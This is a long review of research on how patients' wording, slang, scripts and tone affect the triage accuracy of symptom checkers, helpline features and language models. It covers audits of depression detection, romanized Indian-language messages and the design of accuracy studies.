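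Lists of idioms also go out of date. *Speaking of Hunger*, a study from urban South Africa, summarizes Nichter's view that idioms blend old forms with new ones and gain or lose importance as circumstances change. *Highly Sensitive Person* (2026) describes a recent example in Tokyo, where visitors to a café used the English-derived label in the title to talk about their discomfort. The label needs no doctor's confirmation and carries little of the stigma of a diagnosis. It is also so mild that a listener could easily mistake it for a remark about personality.

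Young people's slang changes even faster. "Unalive" spread on social media as a way to mention death and suicide without triggering moderation, but many teenagers now use it as an ordinary euphemism rather than to avoid a filter. Other slang causes false alarms, such as "kms", short for "kill myself", which is usually a joke about homework or an embarrassing moment but is occasionally serious. A word list can't separate the jokes from the serious uses because the difference lies in the rest of the conversation.

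*Understanding Gen Alpha Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested four language models on 100 recent slang expressions from games, social media and videos. The models often failed to detect harassment or manipulation in them. Detecting harassment is a different problem from detecting suicidal thoughts, and those models are now old. But slang keeps changing after a model's training ends, so newer models will face a similar problem.

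### Depression and race on Facebook

Researchers have also measured how much these differences in what people say affect software. In *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race*, Rai, Stade and colleagues (2024) recruited 868 English speakers in the US, half Black and half White, matched on age and gender. Participants filled in the PHQ-9, a standard nine-question measure of depression, and shared their Facebook status updates.

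Earlier research found that people with depression use "I", "me" and "my" more often. Rai and colleagues found that this held for White participants. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use didn't change with the severity of depression. The researchers also looked at 23 groups of negative words that were associated with depression in the whole sample. Five of them, including words about worthlessness, self-criticism and not belonging, were associated with depression only in White participants.

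They then trained models to predict the depression score from a person's posts. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on White participants | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Trained on Black participants | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A correlation of 0.39 means that the predictions account for about 15% of the variation in scores, which is too little to diagnose anyone. At 0.13 they account for less than 2%. Surprisingly, the second row shows that even a model trained on Black users' posts didn't work for them, so their absence from the training data can't be the only problem. The amount of training data was similar in both cases, so that can't explain the gap either.

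Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black users' posts, or that it may show in features they didn't measure, such as tone of voice. Facebook posts are written for friends and relatives, and people may write differently to a chatbot in private. The study measured depression rather than suicide risk, so it can't show how many urgent messages a classifier would miss. But it does establish that a detector can work moderately well on average while being nearly useless for one group, and that its designers won't find out unless they test each group separately.

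The models detected hardly any common pattern in the Black participants' posts, so the results do not mean that Black Americans share some other way of expressing depression.

### Helplines that depend on the language of the search

Google shows a box with helpline details above its results when a search suggests suicidal thoughts. To see who gets the box, Scherr, Haim and Arendt (2019), in *Equal access to online information*, programmed virtual users to run searches from servers in 11 countries in 2017. Some searches were about ending one's life and others were about getting help, and native speakers translated them. For searches about ending one's life, the box appeared in India 91% of the time in English, 10% in Hindi and never in Telugu. In Singapore, it appeared 92% of the time in English and never in Mandarin.

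In *Algorithms without frontiers*, Scherr, Arendt and Haim repeated the audit in 17 countries in March and April 2021. The table gives the shares for some of the countries where they tested more than one language.

| Country and language | Searches about ending one's life | Searches for help |
|---|---|---|
| US, English | 100% | 68% |
| US, Spanish | 94% | 25% |
| Canada, English | 100% | 69% |
| Canada, French | 99% | 62% |
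| India, English | 100% | 68% |
| India, Hindi | 13% | 0% |
| India, Telugu | 0% | 0% |
| Singapore, English | 100% | 69% |
| Singapore, Mandarin or Malay | 0% | 0% |

These searches were direct, so euphemism and idiom don't explain the gap. A Telugu speaker could state the problem as plainly as possible and still not see a helpline. Most likely, Google hadn't built the feature properly for some languages, though outsiders can't tell whether it had left out search terms or translated them badly. It did improve the feature elsewhere, and between 2017 and 2021 the rate at which searches about ending one's life showed a helpline rose by 68 percentage points in Germany and by 72 in South Korea.

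The right-hand column is also worrying because, in every row where the box appeared at all, people who searched for help overcoming suicidal thoughts were less likely to see it than people who searched for ways to die. The rates weren't very stable either. About two weeks later, the box appeared for only around 37% of English help-seeking searches in Canada, India and Singapore, while the US rate was still 68%.

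Google may have fixed much of this since 2021, but the audits still show that a safety feature can be nearly perfect in English and absent in the language a user speaks at home.

Language models cover far more languages than Google's box did, but not equally well. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, tested 13 models on health questions in 15 languages. In one task they told the models not to answer when unsure, and measured how often the models held back instead of giving a wrong answer. All 13 did worst in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali, languages with relatively little text to train on. For DeepSeek-R1, a large model, the rate in these languages was 84%, compared with 91% in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali. For the much smaller Phi-4-mini, the rate fell from 91% to 25%. The test used multiple-choice questions, not messages from people in trouble, but a model that is more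 likely to guess in languages it understands less well is still a poor choice for triage.

### One language, two scripts

Many people in India type their language in the Latin alphabet instead of its own script. A Hindi speaker may ask what she can eat by writing "khane me kya kya le skte hai". Romanized text has no standard spelling, so the same word can appear in several forms. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) measured how such text affects triage.

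Their data came from a maternal-health charity in India whose users, like Noora's, send questions by WhatsApp. From about 133,000 conversations, they sampled 3,153 messages: 1,774 in romanized text, 1,058 in native script and 321 in English. The non-English messages were in Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. About four in five of the Hindi messages were romanized, but well under half of the Marathi and Nepali ones were.

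Human annotators labeled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency, or "insufficient information" if it was too vague to judge. They agreed on 87.5% of a sample of 200 messages that they labeled independently. Eight language models then sorted the same messages, using a prompt with triage rules and a list of emergency symptoms.

The study's headline result is a gap of up to 24 points between native and romanized text. That figure is for weighted F1, a score that combines precision and recall. For each label,

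F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and weighted F1 is the average over the three labels, with each label counting in proportion to its number of messages. The 24 points come from the worst combination of model and language, which involved Nepali. Averaged over languages, the five strongest models lost between 1 and 8 points. Sarvam-M, a model built for Indian languages, lost nearly 7.

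Weighted F1 penalizes a misclassified diet question about as much as a missed hemorrhage, so it is not very informative about emergencies. The following breakdown, averaged across four of the strongest models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3-80B and DeepSeek V3), is more informative.

| What the message was | What the models called it | English | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
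| Emergency | Emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Emergency | Non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |

Recall of emergencies hardly changed, falling from 66.8% in native script to 65.4% in romanized text. The main change was an increase in "insufficient information" labels, for both emergencies and non-emergencies. The worst error, calling an emergency a non-emergency, was less common in romanized text (15.3%) than in native script (21.2%).

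Whether romanized text puts patients in more danger therefore depends on how the system handles messages that the models classify as too vague. If it treats them as routine, it misses about a third of emergencies in either script. If it asks a follow-up question and the user's answer shows whether the message is urgent, it could catch up to 84.8% of romanized emergencies and 78.7% of those in native script. However, a quarter of romanized non-emergencies would lead to an unnecessary question, and false alarms would be about twice as common as in native script.

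The difference between scripts is also much smaller than the failures common to all the messages. The models missed roughly a third of emergencies even in English. All four models are more than a year old, and newer ones may well do better.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the script gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at the charity. They multiply the 41 million people its programs have reached by the share of romanized messages (56%) and by an average performance loss of 8.6%. The estimate is too unreliable to use, because it assumes that everyone the charity has ever reached sends a message and it treats a loss in score as an error rate. Most of the errors would also be about messages that weren't urgent.

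### Is the script really to blame?

People who type in the Latin alphabet might write vaguer messages or write about different problems, so Khullar and colleagues compared the scripts using identical content. They took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians had already sorted by urgency, and had GPT-4o translate each one into all six languages, once in native script and once in romanized text. Across five models, weighted F1 was still 5.4 points lower on average for the romanized versions.

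This is good evidence that the script itself matters, but it has limits. Machine romanization is probably tidier than what people type on their phones, and the physicians' three categories differed slightly from the charity's. The physicians used "emergency under some conditions" where the charity used "insufficient information".

One prompt in the control described a patient with stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery. The physicians had classed it as an emergency, and a smaller Qwen model did the same when given the Hindi script. Given the romanized version, the model correctly listed the surgery, pain and fever in its written reasoning and called them red flags, but then chose the conditional category on the grounds that the message lacked detail.

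Another language model read the Qwen model's reasoning for the romanized messages that Qwen had mislabeled, and judged whether Qwen had understood them. It judged that Qwen had understood 73% of the mislabeled real Hindi messages, but had failed to understand 81% of those in Kannada and 74% of those in Telugu. For example, a woman who was seven months pregnant wrote in romanized Punjabi that she couldn't feel her baby move, and Qwen interpreted the message as being about a seven-month-old baby.

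These two failures need different fixes. Better language coverage should help with Kannada, but it won't help much when a model interprets the Hindi correctly but still hesitates.

### Converting the script back

An obvious remedy is to convert romanized text into the native script before triage. Khullar and colleagues used GPT-4o to do this, then ran two models on the converted text.

| Weighted F1 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-80B |
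|---|---|---|
| Native-script messages | 78.5 | 78.2 |
| Romanized messages | 75.9 | 70.5 |
| Romanized, translated into English | 78.9 | 77.1 |
| Romanized, converted to native script | 80.1 | 78.0 |

Conversion recovered essentially all of the loss on this score and did slightly better than translation into English, which may blur some clinical detail.

A better overall score can hide a worse result for emergencies. In a further test, the researchers used a prompt that told the model to convert and clean up the text, then reason step by step before choosing a label. When they applied it to every romanized message, GPT-4o's weighted F1 rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but its recall of emergencies fell from 64.3% to 51.7%, so it missed about one more emergency in every eight. Qwen3-80B's recall rose slightly. The prompt changed two things at once, so it isn't clear whether the conversion or the reasoning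 lowered GPT-4o's recall.

The approach that worked for both models kept their first decision unless it was "insufficient information", and used the longer prompt only on those messages. Recall of romanized emergencies rose to 69.3% for GPT-4o and 71.5% for Qwen3-80B, and weighted F1 also improved. Part of the gain in recall is built into the method, because the second pass skips messages the model has already flagged and so can add emergencies without losing any. It also skips emergencies that the model confidently called routine on the first pass, so those are still missed.

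## How accurate are symptom checkers when researchers audit them?

Published estimates of how often symptom checkers give the right triage advice range from 11.5% to 90%. Most come from tests in which a researcher typed in a case written by a clinician, so they measure the tools' medical logic more than how well the tools handle patients' own words.

### From answers to a triage level

Most symptom checkers have the user pick a complaint, such as stomach pain, and then answer fixed questions, so they never have to interpret a free-form message. *Evaluating the diagnostic and triage performance of digital and online symptom checkers* (2024), an audit based on heart attacks, included one tool that had about 43 questions per case, each answered with yes, no or don't know.

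Chan, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of a new symptom checker in patient triage*, describe a checker built as a decision tree with 247 questions and computational steps. Each answer determines the next step. The designers removed any question whose answer couldn't change the triage advice.

*A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center* (Meer, Rahm and colleagues, 2024) describes SMASS, a Swiss checker with a questionnaire for each of 125 common complaints. The questions screen for red flags, which are signs of possible danger, and the red flags a user reports determine the triage level. Each level combines a time with a place, from "emergency, ambulance" down to "later, self-care". A user who answers "unclear" to five or more questions gets an instruction to see a doctor immediately instead of a triage level.

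A symptom checker's questions can recover a fact the user left out, but the user still has to choose roughly the right questionnaire. Someone who mistakes a heart attack for indigestion will probably open the one for stomach problems, and will get the right advice only if it asks about the chest.

### The 2015 audit and its successors

The standard method comes from Semigran, Linder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage*. They tested 23 free English-language checkers on 45 vignettes from textbooks and other medical sources. Of these cases, 15 were emergencies, 15 needed a doctor but not urgently, and 15 were suitable for self-care. According to Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers*, two physicians independently chose the right level of urgency for each case and then settled their disagreements. A person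 with no other role in the study typed the cases into the checkers.

The symptom checkers gave the right triage advice 57% of the time overall, with individual checkers ranging from 33% to 78%. They were right in 80% of the emergencies, 55% of the non-emergencies and 33% of the self-care cases, so they often sent people to a doctor for problems that would have gone away on their own.

Later audits mostly kept this method but changed parts of it. An Australian team added local cases and a fourth urgency level for problems that need care within a day. Other teams gave the same vignettes to laypeople or language models, which let researchers compare the checkers' advice with what users would have decided alone.

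Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022), in *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, reused the original 45 vignettes after five years. The median checker scored 55.8%, compared with 59.1% in 2015, so accuracy had not improved overall. The newer checkers were also less cautious and missed over 40% of the emergencies.

### Why the estimates vary so much

Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel (2025), in *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, reviewed 19 studies. The table's first row gives the lowest and highest overall accuracy, and the other rows give the average for each urgency level, with the range in brackets.

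| | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 11.5–90.0% | 57.8–76.0% | 47.3–62.4% |
| Emergencies | 74.5% (57–100%) | 66.7% (50–86.7%) | 67.9% (57.5–78.6%) |
| Non-emergencies | 69.7% (55–82.5%) | 94.1% (87–100%) | 70.8% (68.4–73.2%) |
| Self-care cases | 42.1% (0–74%) | 10.8% (6.2–16.7%) | 35.6% (25.4–46.7%) |

The first row makes laypeople look more uniform than they are, because their range covers only group averages, while the range for software covers individual tools. No study reported how individual laypeople did. The figures for language models come from just four studies of models that are now very old, such as GPT-3 and GPT-4.

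Some checkers are better than others, but the accuracy of a single checker, Symptomate, ranged from 11.5% in one study to 77.8% in another, so differences between the studies must account for much of the spread. The review's 2024 preprint lists their methods. The study with the 11.5% result used six levels of urgency, while others used only two, and picking the right level is much harder with six. The studies also differed in the cases they used, in who set the right answers (a panel of physicians or a single triage nurse), and in how many people typed in the cases (one in some studies, eight in another).

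Kopka and colleagues found a high or unclear risk of bias in 17 of the 19 studies, most often because of how the researchers chose the cases. They neither recommend nor discourage using these tools in general, which seems right given how much the results differ.

### A language-model tool that wasn't cautious enough

Patwardhan (2026), in *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*, tested Verily's Personal Health Assistant, a newer kind of checker that runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and asks its questions in conversation. The study used 772 synthetic cases based on a published handbook for nurses who triage by telephone. In each case, a simulated patient chatted with the assistant and revealed details only when asked. Up to five physicians then read the case and the conversation without seeing the assistant's advice, and their most common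 answer was counted as correct.

Verily had set a limit for each type of error in advance. To pass, the whole 95% confidence interval had to be below the limit.

| Error | Cases | Rate (95% interval) | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage of urgent cases | 28 of 406 | 6.9% (4.6–9.8%) | 5% | Failed |
| Under-triage of non-urgent cases | 56 of 305 | 18.4% (14.2–23.2%) | 15% | Failed |
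| Over-triage | 40 of 364 | 11.0% (8.0–14.7%) | 30% | Passed |

The 2015 checkers tended to be cautious, but this tool missed too many urgent cases even though it had plenty of room for more false alarms. It recommended a non-urgent appointment in 27 of the 28 urgent cases it missed and self-care in the other. A separate test found that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health also under-triaged emergencies.

Most of the errors were in cases where the physicians disagreed. The physicians all agreed on 312 of the urgent cases, and the assistant missed three of those (1%). It missed 25 of the other 94 (about 27%). An audit that used only clear-cut cases would have made the assistant look almost perfect.

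Verily funded the study and employed everyone who wrote it, though a company has little reason to exaggerate its own product's failures. A bigger concern is that real patients could be harder to triage. The assistant received every patient's medical history, including a summary of the past year's visits, which many real users couldn't provide. Patwardhan also warns that real patients may leave things out, use unexpected words or change their story halfway through, and that synthetic cases may not capture culturally and linguistically diverse descriptions.

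### The translation before the test

One of the 2015 vignettes describes a 67-year-old woman with chronic lung disease who has "3 days of worsening dyspnea" and a cough "productive of green, purulent sputum". A real patient would more likely write that she can't catch her breath and keeps coughing up green stuff. Another vignette, about a painful eye, includes physical exam results, which someone using an app at home wouldn't have.

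The people who wrote these cases knew the diagnosis, chose which facts mattered, and described them in medical language. The urgent facts are therefore rarely missing or hard to recognize.

The person typing then translates the case a second time, into the checker's menus and yes-or-no answers. Hammoud, Douglas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Symptom Checkers*, argue that physicians should do this job. They see the typist's task as only transferring facts from the vignette to the tool, and they argue that a checker shouldn't be blamed for wrong answers caused by wrong input. This tests a checker's medical logic fairly, but a hospital or regulator deciding whether to offer the tool to the public needs to know how it performs when patients do the typing.

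Some evidence suggests that a symptom checker's measured accuracy depends on who enters the symptoms. In *Accuracy of a Chatbot (Ada) in the Diagnosis of Mental Disorders* (2019), psychotherapists, students and laypeople entered the same cases of adult mental disorders into the symptom checker Ada. Agreement with the textbook diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.78 for the psychotherapists and 0.64 for everyone together. This suggests that the tool looks more accurate when experts enter the cases, but only six people entered them, and the study tested diagnosis, not urgency. Meczner, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers*, also warn that accuracy measured with only a few people entering cases partly reflects those people.

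Test cases based on real patients can still lack the patients' own wording. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* (2025) used cases that a health service had once triaged wrongly, which should be a hard test. The checker got 91% of them right. But the vignettes came from official reports and physicians typed them in, and the researchers acknowledge that patients would probably have described their symptoms differently.

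### Vignettes in patients' own words

Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, took their cases from real people who were trying to decide whether to seek care. They collected two weeks of posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians answer questions. They drew 45 posts at random, with quotas to match the mix of complaints that people bring to symptom checkers. They corrected typos and added metric units but otherwise kept the original wording. Two physicians decided how urgent each post was.

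Symptom checkers and language models were more accurate on the posts than on the 2015 vignettes, and laypeople were about equally accurate on both. If patients' wording confuses these tools, they should have been less accurate on the posts.

However, the two sets also contain different proportions of urgent cases. The 2015 set has 15 at each level, whereas the posts comprise 2 emergencies, 30 non-emergencies and 13 self-care cases. Language models recommend a non-urgent appointment for almost everything, so they score better on any set that consists mostly of non-emergencies. On the 2015 vignettes they got 66.7% of emergencies, 88.0% of non-emergencies and 18.7% of self-care cases right. With the same success rates and the posts' mix of cases, their overall accuracy would be

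(2 × 66.7% + 30 × 88.0% + 13 × 18.7%) / 45 = 67.0%

The table applies this adjustment to all three groups.

| | 2015 vignettes | 2015 vignettes, adjusted to the posts' mix | Patients' posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom checkers | 48.9% | 52.0% | 67.8% |
| Language models | 57.8% | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| Laypeople | 60.9% | 62.1% | 62.4% |

For language models, the mix of cases accounts for nearly all of the improvement. For checkers, it accounts for only about 3 of the 19 points, but the comparison has other problems. The results on the 2015 vignettes were from 2020, and the checkers may have changed since then. In addition, two students typed each post into each checker, and the researchers counted the case as solved if either student got the right answer. On the older vignettes, the checkers had only one chance.

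The two students typed the same posts into the same checkers, but over-triage made up 52.5% of one student's errors and 74.0% of the other's.

Kopka and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of wording from other differences between the two sets. Doing so would require giving a tool the same cases in both a clinician's words and a patient's, which none of these audits did. It is therefore unknown whether patients' wording makes symptom checkers less accurate.

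The evidence on emergencies is even more limited. The 12 checkers' 75% success rate comes from 24 results on two emergency posts, and the difference from 54.4% on the older vignettes could be chance. The five language models scored 50%, or five right answers out of ten.

In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) gave the same 45 posts to 22 OpenAI models, ten times each. The best, o1-mini, got 74% right, and newer models up to GPT-5.2 were no better overall. Every model except GPT-5 recognized both emergencies every time, and GPT-5 recognized them in 35 of 40 attempts. About 70% of all errors were in self-care cases, where a model can only err by being too cautious. That is reassuring, but two emergencies are too few to show how many indirectly worded ones a model would miss.

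The researchers also left out some of the hardest messages by excluding posts with too little detail to triage, such as a single sentence about foot pain. Those are the posts where a tool most needs to ask a question. The physicians who set the correct answers saw only the posts. If a man blames lunch for the pressure in his chest and doesn't mention that he is sweating, the physicians may well call it a non-emergency, and a checker that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

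### When patients enter their own symptoms

The best way to test a symptom checker is to let patients use it and then find out what was wrong with them. Few researchers have done so. In Kopka and colleagues' review, patients entered their own symptoms in three of the 14 studies of symptom checkers and in none of the four studies of language models.

Chan and colleagues put a tablet with their checker in the waiting rooms of two Canadian emergency departments and 13 family practices. For the 581 patients in the analysis, they worked out the right level of care from what the treating doctor had diagnosed and done, not from what the patient had typed. The checker was right for 73% of patients, while 58% of patients had chosen the right place to go on their own. Nearly all of the checker's advantage came from people in emergency departments, many of whom didn't need to be there.

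The checker recognized all ten emergencies, but ten is a small sample, so its true recall could be as low as about 72%. The sickest patients were also unlikely to take part, since many arrived by ambulance and others felt too ill to use a tablet.

Chan and colleagues excluded another 135 patients because what they told the checker had little to do with what the doctor recorded. In one example, the patient asked the checker for help with violence against women, and the doctor diagnosed an ear infection. The researchers suspect that many of these patients were just trying out the tablet. They may be right, but a patient who finds a subject hard to raise with a doctor could produce the same mismatch, so these may have been some of the most interesting patients in the study for research on indirect language.

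Meer and colleagues ran a much larger study, in which 2,543 patients at a Swiss hospital used SMASS on a tablet. A physician read the checker's summary of each patient's answers and judged the advice not urgent enough in 210 cases (8.3%). Two more physicians agreed in 50 of them. A panel of five then read those 50 cases along with the hospital's discharge reports. A majority of the panel judged four of the cases potentially dangerous, but the vote wasn't unanimous for any of the four.

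This is good evidence that SMASS gives sensible advice based on the answers it receives, but much weaker evidence about patients who play their symptoms down. If a patient's answers sounded harmless, the first physician would probably have agreed with the checker, and the final panel would not have compared those answers with the discharge report. The study also left out people who couldn't use a tablet or communicate in German, French, Italian or English. The lead author founded the company that makes SMASS, though an independent statistician analyzed the data.

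### New rules for audits

Kopka and Feufel (2026) propose a standard audit procedure, the Symptom Checker Accuracy Reporting Framework (SCARF). Auditors first define who will use the tool and for what decision, and then sample real cases from that population. Two panels of physicians agree on the right answers. At least two people enter every case into the tool, choosing "not sure" when the vignette doesn't contain the answer to a question. The auditors report accuracy for each level of urgency, along with over-triage and how safe the advice is. Tools that do well go on to tests with users and then to a clinical trial.

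Imperial College London's *Clinical vignettes in benchmarking the performance of online symptom checkers* points out that the answers counted as correct can change when a different panel of physicians considers the same vignette, and calls for tests with real patients' stories.

SCARF would make audits much easier to compare and should end the reliance on textbook cases, but two of its rules could hide the effects of indirect language. Its recommended typing instructions allow synonyms, so the typist may still translate a patient's phrase into the checker's term. Auditors must also drop vignettes on which the generally better tools do no better than the weaker ones, and may drop vignettes that no tool solves. They could therefore drop an emergency worded so unusually that every checker misses it. Auditors may keep such a case if it is clinically plausible and physicians can solve it, and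 they should do so when testing indirect language. Kopka and Feufel leave open how to test atypical cases, partly because the right answers are hard to establish.

*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* (2026) condenses 50,000 real triage assessments into 514 vignettes, each weighted by how common such cases are. This should give auditors a realistic mix of ages, symptoms and urgency, and far more than two emergencies. But the vignettes are computer-generated summaries of many assessments, and experts still plan to edit them, so they won't preserve any particular patient's words.

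## Does a patient's wording change the advice a language model gives?

Researchers have given language models the same case in two wordings, which the symptom checker audits never did. This helps separate the effect of how people describe a problem from the effect of what they leave out. Nearly all of these studies measure the model's advice, such as whether to see a doctor, and not whether an input classifier would flag the message.

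### Nine ways to change a message

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) used 147 posts from r/AskDocs and 61 cancer cases written by GPT-4, each with a question from the patient. They excluded conditions specific to one sex and changed each message in nine ways. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, added uncertain or colorful language, turned periods into exclamation marks, inserted typos or stray spaces, and put everything in lowercase or capitals. The colorful version of one patient's plain report of a rash added "Oh god" at the start.

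GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model built for medicine, each answered every version three times. The researchers then used the smaller Llama to determine from each answer whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource.

Language models sometimes change their answer even when the question stays the same. The researchers therefore repeated the unchanged questions and subtracted the resulting flips. The table shows the remaining flips, in percentage points, for the question about managing at home, averaged across the models.

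| Change to the message | Answer flipped either way | Flipped to self-care | Wrongly flipped to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Stray spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lowercase | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
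| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so it can exceed the one before it.

The study is best known for a "7 to 9 percent increase in self-management suggestions", which is how MIT News reported it in *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*. The table doesn't support that reading. The figure is in percentage points, not a relative increase, and it counts flips in both directions. On the paper's own averages, flips to self-care rose by 4.6 points and wrong flips to self-care by 4.1. (Simple means of the nine rows are slightly lower, at 3.8 and 3.6.)

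The other flips presumably went toward more care. If so, typos and uncertain language mostly made the models more cautious, and the net rise in self-care advice was small or zero. The evidence of reduced care is clearer for the question about seeing a clinician. Flips on that question rose less, by 2.8 points on average, but flips away from advising a visit rose by 3.8 points, while flips toward it became slightly rarer.

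Overall accuracy didn't change, so the new wording must have corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. That isn't very reassuring for triage, because wrongly telling a sick person to stay home usually does more harm than an unnecessary appointment.

In most comparisons about seeing a clinician, the models changed their advice more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly withdrew advice to see one. On managing at home, their advice changed more often for men, but they wrongly told more women to stay at home. The often-quoted figure of about 7% more errors for women comes from the messages with stray spaces. Similar gaps appeared when Gourabathina and colleagues removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed, even though the best model guessed correctly only 55% of the time. The models may therefore be reacting to something in the writing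 or the complaint that they associate with women.

A separate test measured diagnostic accuracy on 1,333 exam-style cases. Seven of the changes lowered accuracy by about 7 points on average, and the drop was about the same whether the model read the whole case at once or asked the patient questions one at a time.

The researchers repeated the advice experiment with the models' randomness turned off, but the exact numbers are hard to interpret. The researchers assume in the text that unchanged messages produce no flips, while the accompanying table lists a flip rate of 24% for them.

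Changing the wording without changing the facts is also difficult. The smaller Llama made the gender and tone changes, and the researchers checked them by hand. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), a language model rewrote 60 cases in a patient's voice and was told not to add or remove any fact. A physician judged that eight of the rewrites had altered the urgency or the content, four of them by softening urgent cues, and the researchers replaced all eight. If a similar share of errors went unnoticed in other studies, some of the apparent effect of wording comes from changed information.

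### Do human readers change their advice too?

GPT-4 and Llama 3 are now old, and the same group has since published two follow-ups. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave 800 texts to four models, again including GPT-4 and Llama 3, and to 36 medical students, whom the paper calls clinicians. Some texts changed the patient's gender or the tone, and others were AI-written conversations or summaries. Three students read each text, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

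The students recommended self-care about 37 percentage points more often than the models, which hardly ever did. This seems to conflict with the worry that models send sick people home, but the models here answered yes or no in the role of a physician, while those in the earlier study wrote free-form replies to the patient.

The paper concludes that gender and style affect models more than people. It measures stability by mutual information, which is how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the changed one:

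MI = Σ P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where *a* and *b* are the yes-or-no answers before and after the change, and the sum covers all four combinations. The students scored higher on nearly every comparison.

However, mutual information can't exceed the variation in the answers. A model that recommends self-care in 2% of cases can score at most 0.14 bits, even if its answers never change, while a reader who recommends it in 40% of cases can score up to 0.97. The models' low scores on self-care may therefore reflect how rarely they recommended it rather than how often their answers changed. Gender and style also made no significant difference, in either group, to how often the readers of a text agreed with each other.

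When the students read AI-written summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended self-care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often, while the models' recommendations barely changed. The students may have changed their advice because the summaries left out or softened important details. This matters for any service that has a model summarize a patient's messages before a nurse reads them.

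The second follow-up, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is more convincing. It recruited ten physicians with an average of 12 years' experience, and counted the majority view of three physicians on the original message as correct. The tone changes were also subtler, with at most one or two words such as "really" or "maybe" in a sentence. The last column of the table averages over two changes of tone and two of gender, and covers only cases where the physicians' majority advice stayed the same.

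| | Accuracy on original messages | Change after rewording (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

The physicians appear stable partly because the comparison excludes cases where their majority opinion changed. The models' losses are still informative, because most physicians saw no reason to change the advice in the remaining cases. Higher accuracy didn't mean greater stability, since MedGemma was both the least accurate model and the most stable.

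Colorful language again lowered some models' accuracy more than any other change did. Across all cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 points and Qwen's by 16. This time, though, most models erred toward recommending unnecessary care, and rewording often made that worse. Qwen was a partial exception, since some changes led it to miss more patients who needed care. Tone can therefore change a model's advice, but the direction of the change differed between studies. Developers would have to test the particular model and prompt they use.

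### Informal wording and low health literacy

People with low health literacy often write informally, but health literacy and formality are distinct, and *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately. The study used formal and colloquial versions of 60 health questions, each written either with medical terms and a clear structure or without them, in English and Chinese. Varying how the questions were framed brought the total to 4,320 prompts.

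Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered these prompts. Another model rated how much useful information each reply had lost, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The table shows the average effects in points on that scale, where positive numbers are worse.

| | Low health-literacy wording | Colloquial wording |
|---|---|---|
| Key information lost overall | +0.117 | −0.003 (no clear effect) |
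| Less complete | +0.099 | −0.015 (no clear effect) |
| Less practical guidance | +0.078 | −0.039 |

Colloquial wording did not make replies worse, and it made them slightly more practical. Low health-literacy wording made replies slightly worse in all five models. The choice of model mattered much more than wording, with a gap of 0.79 points between the best and worst models. The models answered every question, and two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies.

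These results are encouraging for newer models, but Xu and colleagues chose low-risk questions, such as the age limits for a vaccine. They excluded suicide and acute crises, so *MIRA* can't show whether a model would miss an emergency.

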